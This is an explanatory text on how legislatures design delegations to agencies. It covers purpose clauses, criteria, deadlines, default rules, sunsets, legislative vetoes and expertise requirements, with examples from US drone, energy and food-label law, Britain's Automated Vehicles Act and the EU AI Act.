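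Courts may rely on purposes more than their opinions show. *The Enacted Purposes Canon* argues that for decades the Supreme Court has followed, without drawing attention to it, a principle that judges may not read a statute in a way that negates its stated purposes. Judges also infer purposes that Congress never enacted. In *Are We All Textualists Now?*, Kovner (2026), a federal trial judge who once clerked for Justice Scalia, describes a 2024 case about a law that let more drug offenders receive sentences below the usual minimum. The majority reasoned that the law should separate serious offenders from less serious ones, while the dissent stressed that Congress had wanted shorter sentences. Each accused the other of relying on purpose. An enacted purpose clause would have given both sides the same text to start from, though it might not have ended the argument.

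A purpose clause cannot create a power. In 2008 the FCC ordered the cable company Comcast to stop interfering with customers who used file-sharing software, relying mainly on policies that Congress had declared for the internet. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, held that statements of policy do not by themselves give an agency responsibilities. Arnold & Porter (2010), a law firm, noted that such statements can still guide an agency in using a power it has, but that the FCC had not connected them to one. Policy statements can also count against an agency. In 2025 the Sixth Circuit cited the same list of policies as support for striking down the net neutrality rules.

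A drafter can strengthen a purpose clause by referring to it in the delegation itself, for example by requiring that every rule "further the purposes in section 2". The cross-reference also makes the clause easier to find. Shobe explains that the office that compiles the U.S. Code usually moves findings and purposes into notes, and sometimes omits them, but may keep them in the main text when cross-references tie a law together.

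Even then, an agency can comply with the words fairly easily, since it can quote a broad purpose in support of almost any rule. The stated aim usually remains valid, because legislators rarely stop wanting safe cars, but findings of fact usually do not. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 included a finding that 43 million Americans had disabilities. The figure apparently described the problem, but in 1999 the Supreme Court relied on it to limit whom the law protected when it ruled against two short-sighted pilots whom an airline had rejected. The Court reasoned that counting everyone whose condition glasses or medicine could correct would have produced a much larger number. Congress overturned the decision in 2008.

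### Criteria

Criteria are tests that every rule made under a statute must meet. Bull's model example is the law on appliance energy standards, which requires the Energy Department to aim for the "maximum improvement in energy efficiency" that is "technologically feasible and economically justified". A standard is economically justified if its benefits exceed its burdens, and the law lists what the department must weigh, including the effect on manufacturers, the savings in running costs and any loss of usefulness in the product.

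Judges can apply criteria much more readily than purposes. They can strike down a standard if the department never estimated the costs, or ignored evidence that an oven using less energy would leave food undercooked. But they also have to interpret the criteria, and small differences in wording can produce opposite results. In three cases about the EPA, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the agency could take account of what a rule would cost:

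| Words in the statute | Decision | Could the EPA consider cost? |
|---|---|---|
| "requisite to protect the public health" | *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) | No |
| "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact" | *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009) | Yes, if it chose to |
| "appropriate and necessary" | *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) | It had to |

One sentence about cost in each statute would have settled the question. Bull reads the last case as a sign that judges will now usually expect agencies to consider cost unless Congress tells them not to, so a drafter who wants a standard based on health alone should say so in the statute.

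An agency can adjust its estimates to satisfy a criterion without serving its purpose. If benefits must exceed costs, a department that wants a strict standard can assume that a product will last 20 years instead of 12, and one that wants a weak standard can assume a shorter life. A judge will catch an absurd assumption but probably not a generous one. A criterion that requires the agency only to "consider" something is even easier to satisfy, as with the hot air balloons in section 930.

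Some criteria require an agency to make a finding before it can regulate. The EPA, for example, can regulate engines in equipment such as tractors only after it finds that they contribute significantly to ozone or carbon monoxide in more than one area that fails the air standards. This kind of requirement protects against overreach, but an agency that would rather not regulate can put off making the finding.

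Criteria become dated when the thing they govern changes in kind, as the Safety Act's requirement of objective tests did when software began to drive. *Loper Bright* may have made this worse. As an article on SCOTUSblog points out, if judges must find the single best meaning of a statute, that meaning stays fixed once they have found it. A drafter who wants a term to change with the technology should therefore give the agency express power to define it, within stated limits.

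### Why the aims need an order

A list of aims without a ranking gives an agency far more freedom than its length suggests, as the FCC's auction law showed. Suppose a statute tells an agency to promote both safety and access to drone deliveries, and the agency has three options (the figures are invented):

| Rule | Serious injuries a year | Deliveries a day |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot for each drone | 2 | 100,000 |
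| One pilot for ten drones | 3 | 500,000 |
| No pilots | 9 | 900,000 |

The first rule is best for safety, the third is best for access, and the second is a sensible compromise. The agency can defend any of them, and no judge could call any of them drift. Adding privacy or rural service to the list would only give the agency more ways to justify its choice.

Congress could rank the aims and put safety first. That ranking would require one pilot for each drone, even though the second rule would allow 400,000 more deliveries a day with one more injury a year. Strict rankings often have this problem, because the smallest gain on the first aim outweighs any loss on the second.

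Setting a measurable limit on one aim and telling the agency to do as well as possible on the other usually works better than asking it to balance the two. If the statute allowed no more than four serious injuries a year and otherwise asked for as many deliveries as possible, the agency would have to choose the second rule. The appliance law has this form, since it tells the department to maximise efficiency within the limits of feasibility and cost. The agency's discretion then lies in its forecasts. An agency that wanted to drop pilots would have to predict four injuries instead of nine, and anyone could later check that prediction against the number of people hurt, which is impossible with a judgment about the right balance.

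Legislators often have a reason not to rank their aims. A bill may pass only because each group of supporters finds its own aim on the list, and ranking safety above access may lose the votes of members who support the bill for the sake of access. A drafter who cannot get a ranking might still get a limit, such as a cap on injuries, because supporters of access can accept one without conceding that their aim matters less.

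### Prohibitions and exact commands

Prohibitions leave judges the least to interpret, which is why section 336 prevailed over the general safety aim of its own act. But an agency can follow the wording of a ban and still get around it. If the ban is on any "rule or regulation", the agency can use guidance or enforcement instead, so a drafter who wants to cover those should name them too. A ban on acting for a particular reason is weaker than a ban on the act itself. Congress forbade the FCC to base frequency assignments on the money an auction would raise, but an agency that wants the money can usually find another justification.

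Prohibitions tend to become outdated fastest because the agency has no power to adjust them. Exact commands have the same weakness. Congress told landfill operators to install at least two liners, with a system for collecting contaminated liquid above and between them. Bull reports that this design proved impracticable and that the EPA had to add to it at further expense. He would have preferred an instruction to prevent any leak that poses an unreasonable risk to public health. That wording would have avoided the design problem, but it would also have let a lenient EPA decide that one liner was enough.

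A ban can stop an agency from doing too much but not from doing too little, since an agency that does nothing breaks no prohibition. The exception is a temporary ban on something the agency wants to do, lifted once it has done what the legislature asked.

### Britain's standard for self-driving vehicles

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses such a ban. The Secretary of State may not authorise any self-driving vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in effect. The Act sets no date for the statement, but a government that wants the vehicles on the road has a strong reason to write one. In its 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the UK government planned to have the supporting regulations by the second half of 2027.

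The Act also limits the content of the statement. The Secretary of State must frame the principles "with a view to securing" that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without them. The Secretary of State must also consult industry, road users and safety groups. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, while later versions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. A minister could therefore weaken the statement with less scrutiny than it took to adopt it, but not below the level of a careful and competent driver, because the two aims also apply to revisions.

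The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a draft published in June, proposes safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. Parliament expressly left this choice open, so the proposal isn't drift. The department argues that the standard is already higher than that of average drivers, who include people who are tired, distracted or drunk. It adds that a higher standard would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation and delay the benefits of automated vehicles. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that do not get tired, and feared that it would make the public less willing to accept them.

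The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, and rejected it. No self-driving fleet operates at scale in Britain, so for years there would be too little data to tell whether a vehicle met the target. Crash rates also vary between types of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and any count would come too late to help with the decision to authorise. These are reasonable grounds for not using a number at the start. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding to emergency services. An official will therefore have to judge whether a vehicle drives well enough, which NHTSA's standards do not allow.

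The department expects that if each vehicle meets the first aim, by behaving like a careful and competent driver, the roads will become safer overall, which is the second aim. This need not follow. Suppose that average drivers cause two serious crashes per million miles, and self-driving cars, like careful humans, cause one. If the cars take over 10 million miles from average drivers, they prevent 10 crashes. If cheap rides also persuade people to travel 12 million miles by car instead of by train, they add 12. Total crashes would then rise by two even though every car met the first aim. The Secretary of State must report each year on how the fleet performs, and the department says the monitoring will cover both aims, so officials should notice such a rise, but only after authorising the cars. The phrase "with a view to securing" probably means that a court would examine what the minister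 was trying to achieve when writing the principles, not whether crashes fell.

A standard tied to human drivers is unlikely to become too strict over time, but it could become too lax. The department cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. That comparison is with ordinary drivers in American cities, not careful ones in Britain, but if other companies came close to that result, a car that was only as good as a careful human could be much less safe than its competitors and still qualify. The minister could then raise the standard by revising the statement, without a new Act. In the terms of the delegation model, Parliament set a floor and no ceiling, which suits a legislature that worries more about a lenient minister than a strict one.

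## Deadlines, sunsets and scheduled review

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act sets aims for the safety principles but no deadline for the minister to publish them. American statutes often set deadlines for rules, and agencies miss at least half of those deadlines.

### What deadlines change

*Deadlines in administrative law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) examines rulemakings by US federal agencies from the late 1980s to 2003. About 8 percent had a statutory deadline. Congress imposed most of these deadlines on a handful of agencies, led by the EPA with more than 600, and tended to set them for the more important rules.

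An average rulemaking took 511 days, and a deadline shortened it by about 100. Agencies met only 27 percent of deadlines. On average they finished 386 days late, or 508 days late for rules classed as significant. Deadlines may not have caused the whole 100-day reduction, because Congress chooses which rules get one and may choose those that agencies would have hurried anyway.

Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies working to a deadline used interim final rules more often. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) explains that a deadline alone does not give an agency good cause to skip advance comment, but that courts have accepted one as good cause when it was very tight and the statute was complicated. GAO reviewed major rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025 and found that agencies requested comments on 99 percent of the interim final rules. But companies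 may start complying before the comments arrive, which gives the agency less reason to change its mind.

Haste can also weaken the analysis behind a decision. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* summarises two studies that found this. In one, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed drugs faster under deadlines by spending less time on analysis, and was more likely to approve drugs it should have turned down. In the other, the EPA wrote better impact analyses when it had more time.

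A newer count found higher compliance. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, collected about 4,320 statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014, some 2,700 of which had usable information. Agencies met between 46 and 51 percent and missed more than 1,400. Atherley defined compliance broadly, including interim final rules, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when a date was vague, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier figure.

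Some delays are much longer than the averages. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required more than 400 rules within a year. By May 2023 agencies had written 224 of them, and some of those were not final. The REAL ID Act of 2005 set federal standards for driving licences used as identification, but the government had postponed enforcement until May 2025, 17 years after the first compliance deadline (Sylvester, 2024, *Compelling Compliance*).

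Many of the missed deadlines were unrealistic. Atherley found a surprising number of deadlines that allowed less than two years, although agencies need 500 to 600 days just to turn a proposed rule into a final one. The time needed also varies by agency. Without a deadline, the Agriculture Department took 400 days on average and the Department of Health and Human Services took 817.

Legislators may have reasons to set short deadlines anyway. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws passed from 1995 to 2014, found that Congress was more likely to impose rulemaking deadlines when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency. It argues that the allied legislators and president want to lock in their policy before they lose power. If so, the deadline partly protects against coalitional drift, and its length may depend more on the next election than on the work involved. But an agency still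 needs the staff to meet it. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty 2019) found that political conditions and agency capacity both influence whether and when a required rule appears.

### Suing a late agency

A court will compel a late agency to act only if the agency has a duty to take a particular step. Whether it has such a duty depends on small differences in the statute's wording. "Shall issue regulations" usually creates one. Campaigners who sued over the overfishing of herring and shad lost because the statute provided only that the Secretary of Commerce "may" write a plan.

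If Congress set no deadline, most courts decide whether a delay is unreasonable by weighing factors that a federal appeals court in Washington listed in *TRAC* (1984). Judges look mainly at how long the delay has lasted. They also consider any timetable Congress indicated, whether health or only money is at stake, whom the delay harms, and what other work the agency would have to put aside. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith. The results are hard to predict. In 1983 the same court found three years too long for a rule on ethylene oxide, a gas that endangered workers, but in *TRAC* it excused a five-year delay over telephone charges.

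Courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a statutory deadline. In 1999 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, ordered the government to make an overdue decision on habitat for the silvery minnow, an endangered fish. The government blamed the delay on a 13-month spending freeze that Congress had imposed, but the court held that it had to act because under the Administrative Procedure Act judges "shall" compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. The federal appeals court in Washington still weighs several factors before ordering an agency to act. In 1991 it refused to enforce a 180-day limit on reviewing generic drugs, which the FDA admitted it had repeatedly broken. The FDA was behind on every application, so an order would only have moved one company to the front of the queue.

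If a drone operator had sued the FAA in early 2025 for not publishing its proposed Part 108 rule, a judge in Denver would probably have had to order the agency to publish it, but a judge in Washington could have accepted a staff shortage as a reason for the delay.

A successful plaintiff gets a new deadline, because judges can't write the rule. These court-set deadlines seem to work, since Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80 percent of them. Judges can hold officials in contempt, but Wu reports that they very rarely punish anyone, and one survey found only four cases in which they briefly jailed federal officials. Comparing court-set deadlines with statutory ones makes the courts look somewhat more effective than they are, because a judge usually sets the date after hearing how much work remains, whereas Congress sets it before anyone has started.

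Wu suggests rewarding punctual agencies instead. Congress could narrow or remove court review of any rule that an agency finishes on time, which would spare the agency the work of preparing for lawsuits. Courts rarely offer such leniency on their own. Of the 103 appeals decisions Wu found, only two suggested that a judge might review an agency's work more leniently because it had hurried. The reward would help an agency that wants to write the rule but lacks the staff. Wu accepts that it may be inappropriate when the agency and Congress want different things. Overreach is most likely in those cases, and the public most needs court review then.

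### A rule that takes effect by itself

A default rule is written into the statute and takes effect if the agency misses its deadline, so unlike a lawsuit, it doesn't need a plaintiff or a willing judge. On the 0-to-10 scale used earlier, an agency that wrote no rule left policy at 0. If the statute sets a default of 5, policy moves to 5 when the agency misses the deadline.

The choice of default also changes who wants the agency to hurry. A 1984 law banned certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste on land unless the EPA found, within a fixed period, that the ban was unnecessary. Companies that used those methods would normally have gained from delay, but under this law they needed the EPA to finish its review on time.

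The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which required nutrition information on packaged food, used a milder default. The FDA had 24 months to issue final rules, and if it failed, its proposed rules would become final. The agency published its main proposals in November 1991 and received more than 40,000 comments. It missed the deadline of November 8, 1992, and the proposals became final that day.

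The November default rules lasted 59 days. In *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993), the FDA revoked them and issued final rules that took account of the comments. It skipped a new round of notice and comment because, it said, companies would otherwise have to print labels for one set of rules and then reprint them for another. No company had yet had to comply with the November rules. The FDA concluded that the default had worked by pushing everyone to settle the issues. This is probably right, since an agency known for missing deadlines finished only about two months late. A case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found drawbacks as well. The agency neglected other duties, passed decisions down to junior staff and arguably had too little time for some of the science.

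Under this kind of default, an agency that prefers its own proposal to any version the comments might force on it can wait for the deadline. This weakness did no harm in 1992, but legislators who distrust the agency should write the default themselves.

In 2007 Congress set a default standard for light bulbs, but the default failed for more than three years. The Energy Department had until January 1, 2017 to issue any new standards for general-purpose bulbs. If it did not complete the work as required, or if its rule saved too little energy, it had to prohibit sales of bulbs that gave less than 45 lumens of light per watt from January 1, 2020. (A traditional filament bulb gives about 13.) But from 2011 to 2017 a rider on spending bills stopped the department from enforcing the existing standards for filament bulbs. The department took this to mean that it could not analyse new ones either,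 so the rider in effect blocked the work that would have avoided the default.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2022) recounts that officials assumed in 2016 that the ban would apply. In 2019, under a new president, the department decided that the ban did not apply. It reasoned that the 2017 deadline applied only if it had first found that the standards needed tightening, and it had made no such finding. Fifteen states and several campaign groups sued. In 2022, after another change of president, the department reversed itself and held that the ban should have applied since January 2020. According to inside.lighting's *DOE Seeks New Path for Future Light Bulb Standards* (2026), retailers had to stop selling the bulbs in August 2023, 43 months late, and the rules were still in force in July 2026. The department's *DOE Finalizes Efficiency Standards for Lightbulbs to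 Save Americans Billions* announced a stricter standard, above 120 lumens per watt for the most common bulbs, from July 2028.

The wording gave the department two ways to avoid the ban. First, the default depended on whether officials had properly completed a rulemaking, which was open to dispute, whereas the food-label default depended only on whether final rules existed on a certain day. Second, the law told the department to prohibit sales instead of prohibiting them directly, so the manufacturers' association argued that nothing was banned until the department issued an order. A drafter can avoid both problems by making the date the only trigger and addressing the ban to sellers.

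### Three things that can expire

A sunset is a date on which a power or rule lapses unless someone renews it. Legislators can attach one to the whole statute, to the agency's power to make rules, or to each rule, with quite different results.

When a whole statute lapses, its limits on the executive lapse too. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which governed export controls before the 2018 Act, expired in August 2001. Presidents kept its regulations in force for 17 years by declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Exporters faced much the same rules, but under a law that Congress had not written to control exports.

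When only an agency's power lapses, its existing rules and permissions survive but it cannot add to them. After the FCC's auction authority ended in March 2023, carriers kept their licences, while the frequencies that DISH's partners had given up sat unsold. For a fast-changing technology, this can leave old rules in force that the agency cannot update.

When each rule has its own expiry date, the agency or legislature must repeatedly decide whether to keep it. Idaho's administrative rules expire every year unless the legislature extends them. In 2019 the two chambers quarrelled and adjourned without extending them, so the whole code, more than 8,000 pages, was due to expire on July 1. Governor Brad Little reissued most of it as temporary rules and let some chapters lapse. Annual expiry was meant to give legislators control over rules, but that year it let the governor decide which ones to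 keep.

### Evidence from the states

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. These laws mostly set expiry dates for agencies rather than rules. Around a dozen states later repealed or suspended theirs, largely because the reviews took so much time and money.

Texas has kept its sunset system since 1977. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews each agency, usually every 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. By the commission's count, Texas has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and closed about 50 more whose work moved elsewhere. Many were small, and the legislature could have closed them without a sunset, so the count does not show how many closed because of the schedule. The reviews may have more effect through the renewal bills, which often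 rewrite an agency's duties.

Russell Sobel and John Dove compared how the fifty states review rules in a 2012 working paper for the Mercatus Center, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation. They found that sunset provisions for rules were the method most consistently associated with less regulation. This is evidence only about the quantity of rules, and a state can have fewer because officials dropped rules that went beyond the statute or rules that the statute required.

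### Who gains when renewal is blocked

In ordinary lawmaking, a chamber that dislikes a law has to persuade the other chamber and the executive to change it. With a sunset, the law expires unless its supporters persuade both chambers and the executive to renew it.

On the 0-to-10 scale, the House's ideal point is 3, the Senate's is 5 and the President's is 7, and the original law set policy at 5. Without a sunset, the House cannot move policy to 3, because the Senate and President both prefer 5. With a sunset, policy returns to 0 unless all three agree on a renewal, so the House can refuse anything but 3. The Senate and President would both be better off accepting 3, which is closer to their ideal points than 0 is. If an election moves the House's ideal point to 2, the House prefers 0 to 5 and can let the law expire.

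The same bargaining can correct overreach. Suppose the agency has drifted to 6.5 and the President would normally veto any attempt to move it back. At renewal, the House and Senate can offer the President a law at 5 or no law at all, and the President will accept 5. But the House has no reason to stop at 5, and because the advantage goes to whoever minds a lapse least, the correction may move policy to 3 or lower.

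Texas legislators have bargained this way. In 2017 several state agencies were due to expire, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the state Senate, used the bill that would renew them as leverage for unrelated bills on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use. The regular session ended without a renewal, so the governor had to call a special session. Legislators then renewed the medical board but did not pass the toilet bill. Two years later they failed to renew the plumbing board, and the governor kept it open with emergency powers he had claimed after a hurricane.

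If a rule implements a duty in a statute that is still in force, letting the rule lapse produces a shortfall, because the agency still has to regulate but no longer has a regulation. This can happen without a vote or stated reasons, and the people the rule protected may learn of it only afterwards.

### Expiry dates by executive order

On April 9, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to put expiry dates on energy rules. The order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, covered the Energy Department, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several bureaus of the Interior Department, among others. Existing rules under the statutes listed in the order would expire one year after the agency adopted the sunset, and new rules would expire within five years. An agency could extend a rule for up to five years at a time after asking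 the public about the rule's costs and benefits. The order exempted permitting systems that a statute authorises.

Supporters argue that agencies rarely look back at old rules and that an expiry date forces them to. That is a fair criticism of agencies, but this sunset works differently from the Texas one. The Texas legislature decides whether an agency continues, while under the order the executive decides whether to keep implementing Congress's laws. An agency normally has to propose a repeal, answer comments and explain itself, but under the order it could end a rule by not acting.

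The government could reply that agencies give their reasons when they adopt the sunset. But a single explanation would then have to cover many rules made for different purposes, and a court might not accept it. Some statutes also forbid letting rules expire. The order covered the appliance efficiency laws, for example, which bar the Energy Department from weakening a standard once it has set one. The order applies only so far as the law allows, so an official would have to exempt such rules or risk a lawsuit. In October 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission proposed expiry dates for some of its own regulations.

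### Reports, duties to re-decide, and vetoes

A legislature can also return to a rule on schedule without letting it lapse.

| Design | What the agency must do | If nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the legislature | Describe what it has done | The rule continues |
| Duty to re-decide | Keep, change or repeal the rule, with reasons | The agency's new decision stands |
| Legislative veto | Submit the rule and wait | The rule takes effect |

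A reporting requirement is the weakest of these. Under a 2023 amendment to the main US law on environmental reviews, agencies must tell two congressional committees each year which reviews they finished late, and why. The Council on Environmental Quality contacted 14 departments and 40 independent agencies, and its *Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines* collects two years of these explanations. These reports make delay visible, but an agency can comply with the requirement just by explaining why it was late.

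Outsiders can enforce a duty to re-decide. At least every six years, the Energy Department must either propose a stronger standard for each covered appliance or publish a finding that none is needed. It can be sued for missing the date, and anyone harmed by a poorly reasoned finding can challenge it. The drafter has to require a decision and not just a review. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department began reviewing its environmental procedures and then did nothing more for over six years. In 2017 a court refused to intervene because the regulation required the department to review its procedures but did not plainly require it to finish.

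A legislative veto lets the legislature cancel an agency's decision without passing a law. Congress put such vetoes into nearly 200 statutes before the Supreme Court ruled against them in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and the Attorney General had suspended his deportation. The statute allowed either chamber to overrule the Attorney General, and in 1975 the House did. The Court held that the vote changed Chadha's legal rights and so was an act of lawmaking, which the Constitution requires both chambers to pass and present to the President. A vote by both chambers does not make a legislative veto constitutional, and the courts also struck down the two-chamber veto over FTC rules that Congress created in 1980 and used against a rule on used cars.

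Justice White objected in dissent that without the legislative veto Congress must either stop delegating or lose control of what it delegates. The earlier example supports his point, because the President could not have protected the rule at 6.5 if the House and Senate could have cancelled it on their own. The majority answered that the framers had wanted lawmaking to be difficult, including for Congress.

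### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 goes as far as *Chadha* allows. It requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and delays most major rules for 60 days before they take effect. For a limited period, Congress can cancel a rule by a joint resolution that a Senate minority cannot filibuster. The resolution goes to the President like any other bill. If it becomes law, the agency cannot issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new statute authorizes it.

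A president will rarely sign a resolution cancelling a rule made by his own officials, so the Congressional Review Act works mainly after the presidency changes hands. Rules issued near the end of one Congress get a fresh review period in the next. Congress cancelled only one rule in the Act's first twenty years, a 2001 workplace rule on repetitive strain injuries, but it cancelled 16 in 2017 and 2018, three in 2021, and at least 16 in 2025. Most of these rules came from the previous administration, so the Act has largely helped coalitions undo their predecessors' rules, whether or not those rules had strayed from a statute.

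The Act is also a crude way of correcting drift, because Congress can cancel a rule but not amend it. If the rule is at 6.5 and there is no earlier rule to fall back on, cancellation returns policy to 0. The Senate, whose preferred policy is 5, would rather keep 6.5 than return to 0. Congress also cannot use the Act against an agency that has written nothing, although GAO's decision on the AI Diffusion Rule shows that an announced policy of not enforcing a rule can count as a rule.

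GAO has repeatedly found agencies setting effective dates earlier than the Act's 60-day wait allows. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services explained that long rules can take weeks to prepare for publication. The Act bars courts from reviewing most failures to follow it, so Congress itself has to object to them.

### The EU AI Act's five-year power

The European Union's treaties expressly allow the kind of legislative veto that *Chadha* forbids. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. The Commission can change the list by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of a law. To add a use, it must find that the use falls within an area the list already covers and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It can also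 adjust the conditions under which a listed system is exempt from the duties, and the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The Act gives the Commission these powers for five years from August 1, 2024. The Commission must report on how it has used them at least nine months before the period ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or Council objects at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke the delegation at any time, so the five-year limit adds little to their legal powers. It does set a deadline for the Commission's report, which gives legislators an occasion to review how the powers have been used.

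Each delegated act also goes through an objection period. Suppose that on March 1, 2027, the Commission sends Parliament and Council an act that adds a new use of AI in education. Each has until June 1 to object, and either can extend the period to September 1. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, so a vote of 300 to 200 against the act would not block it. Council objects by a qualified majority of governments. Either institution can block the act but not amend it.

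This arrangement avoids the bargaining that an American sunset causes. A group that wants to end the power must assemble a majority in one institution and cannot end it by blocking a vote. The disadvantage is that the power renews even if neither institution has reviewed it. The Act partly compensates by requiring the Commission to assess each year whether the high-risk list needs changing and to send its findings to Parliament and Council.

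### Late guidelines and new dates

These controls apply to the Commission's use of its delegated powers. Its first important failure concerned a separate duty under the Act, to publish guidelines, with practical examples, on which systems count as high-risk.

| Requirement | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on high-risk systems | February 2, 2026 | Draft published on May 19, 2026 |
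| Duties for listed uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | Moved to August 2028 |

The Commission's draft guidelines came 106 days after the final version was due. If the guidelines had been on time, companies would have had six months between their publication and the first duties, but by the time companies saw a draft, they had less than three. The objection procedure did not help, because guidelines are not delegated acts and there was nothing yet to object to. The Act also had no default, such as a provisional set of examples, that would apply if the Commission was late.

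European standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that companies were meant to use to show compliance. In November 2025, more than two months before its own deadline for the guidelines, the Commission proposed postponing the duties. They would have started a set time after the Commission declared the standards and other support ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The Commission could then have decided when that period began, as the FAA does under section 930, but section 930 sets no latest date. The amendment adopted in 2026 used fixed dates instead.

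Whether a delay that legislators approve counts as drift depends on the delay. The missing guidelines became a shortfall on February 2, 2026, and a later law could not change that, as with drone registration. The postponed duties are not a shortfall, because Parliament and Council changed the statute and the Commission has to follow the new version. If the Parliament elected in June 2024 wanted lighter regulation than the Parliament that had passed the Act three months earlier, the change is coalitional drift, which voters are entitled to bring about.

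The late work helped to produce the vote. Legislators who still wanted the duties to start in August 2026 had to consider imposing them on companies that had neither standards nor guidelines. The Commission, which was responsible for the guidelines, also drafted the postponement, since in the EU it generally has the sole right to propose laws. The case for a 16-month delay would have been much weaker if the preparations had been finished on time. It might not have disappeared, because the postponement was part of a wider package to reduce the burden of EU digital rules, and some governments and companies wanted more time regardless.

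The 1990 food-label law anticipated this problem. FDA's *Food Labeling* (1993) explains that Congress let the agency postpone the labelling duties by up to one year, but only if it found that the original date would cause "undue economic hardship". The FDA estimated that complying by May 1993 would cost $1.5 billion, compared with the $315 million it had estimated for its own labelling proposal a few months before the law passed. It granted the full year, and Congress did not have to amend the statute. The AI Act had no comparable provision, so changing its dates required an amendment. The Commission's proposal to change them also loosened other duties, including the duty to teach staff about AI.

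## Expertise requirements

A deadline can push an agency to act before it knows enough to act well. Legislators who worry about this can add an expertise requirement, which is a statutory duty to have, consult or respond to qualified specialists when making a rule. They can write this requirement in at least six ways.

| Requirement | Drift it checks | Drift it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications for appointees | Mistakes by officials who don't understand the subject | Deliberate drift by qualified people |
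| Standing scientific committee | Rules stricter or weaker than the evidence supports | Rules outside the agency's legal power, and delay |
| Duty to consult another agency | Rules that overlook that agency's concerns | Rules that weigh those concerns and reject them |
| Study before the rule | Overreach without evidence | Shortfall, which the wait can make worse |
| Duty to answer expert advice in writing | Unexplained departures from the advice | Explained departures, and failure to propose a rule |
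| Money and pay for staff | Shortfall from a lack of people | Overreach |

Qualification requirements restrict who can get a job but not what they do in it. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have emergency management experience and at least five years of leadership experience. Someone who meets both conditions may still think the federal government should do less about disasters. A duty to consult is similarly limited. The FCC had to consider transport needs, but it still cut the transport band over the Transportation Department's objections.

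Requiring a study before a rule usually favours whoever gains from delay, but a drafter can reverse that by banning the product until the rule is issued. In 2008 Congress temporarily banned three plastic-softening chemicals in toys, told the Consumer Product Safety Commission to convene an expert panel, and ordered a final rule within 180 days of the panel's report. The panel reported in 2014, and the rule came out in October 2017, almost three years late. The ban protected children in the meantime, but the commission then lifted it for two of the three chemicals, so toymakers had spent nine years avoiding substances that the experts thought acceptable.

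Money helps an agency hire and keep staff. Since 2002, Congress has let the Securities and Exchange Commission pay above the ordinary government scale, which helps it keep lawyers and accountants who could earn more in finance. But a well-paid staff can still regulate too much as easily as too little.

### Knowledge and control

Legislators give up some control when they rely on an agency's expertise. In *Political Control Versus Expertise* (1995), the political scientist Kathleen Bawn assumes that legislators are unsure about both a policy's effects and the agency's aims. An agency insulated from politicians can follow the evidence, which reduces uncertainty about effects but makes the agency's aims harder to predict. Legislators should therefore grant more independence when a subject is technically obscure, and less when they understand the effects and mostly disagree about aims. This advice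 is hard to apply to AI because both uncertainties are large.

In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue that government pay hardly rewards specialist knowledge, so officials acquire it mainly because they care about policy and expect to use what they learn. To have a reason to learn, they need some say over policy and enough job security to stay and use their knowledge. The drawback is that officials who care this much about policy usually have their own views on it.

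In the earlier delegation model, the right number of testing days was 7 or 13, and the agency wanted 2 more than that. Suppose the agency must now run a study to find out which number is right, and the effort adds 5 to its loss.

| Days the statute allows | Value of the study to the agency | Does it study? | Legislature's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 9 | Yes | 4 |
| 7 to 13 | 7 | Yes | 2 |
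| 9 to 11 | 2 | No | 10 |

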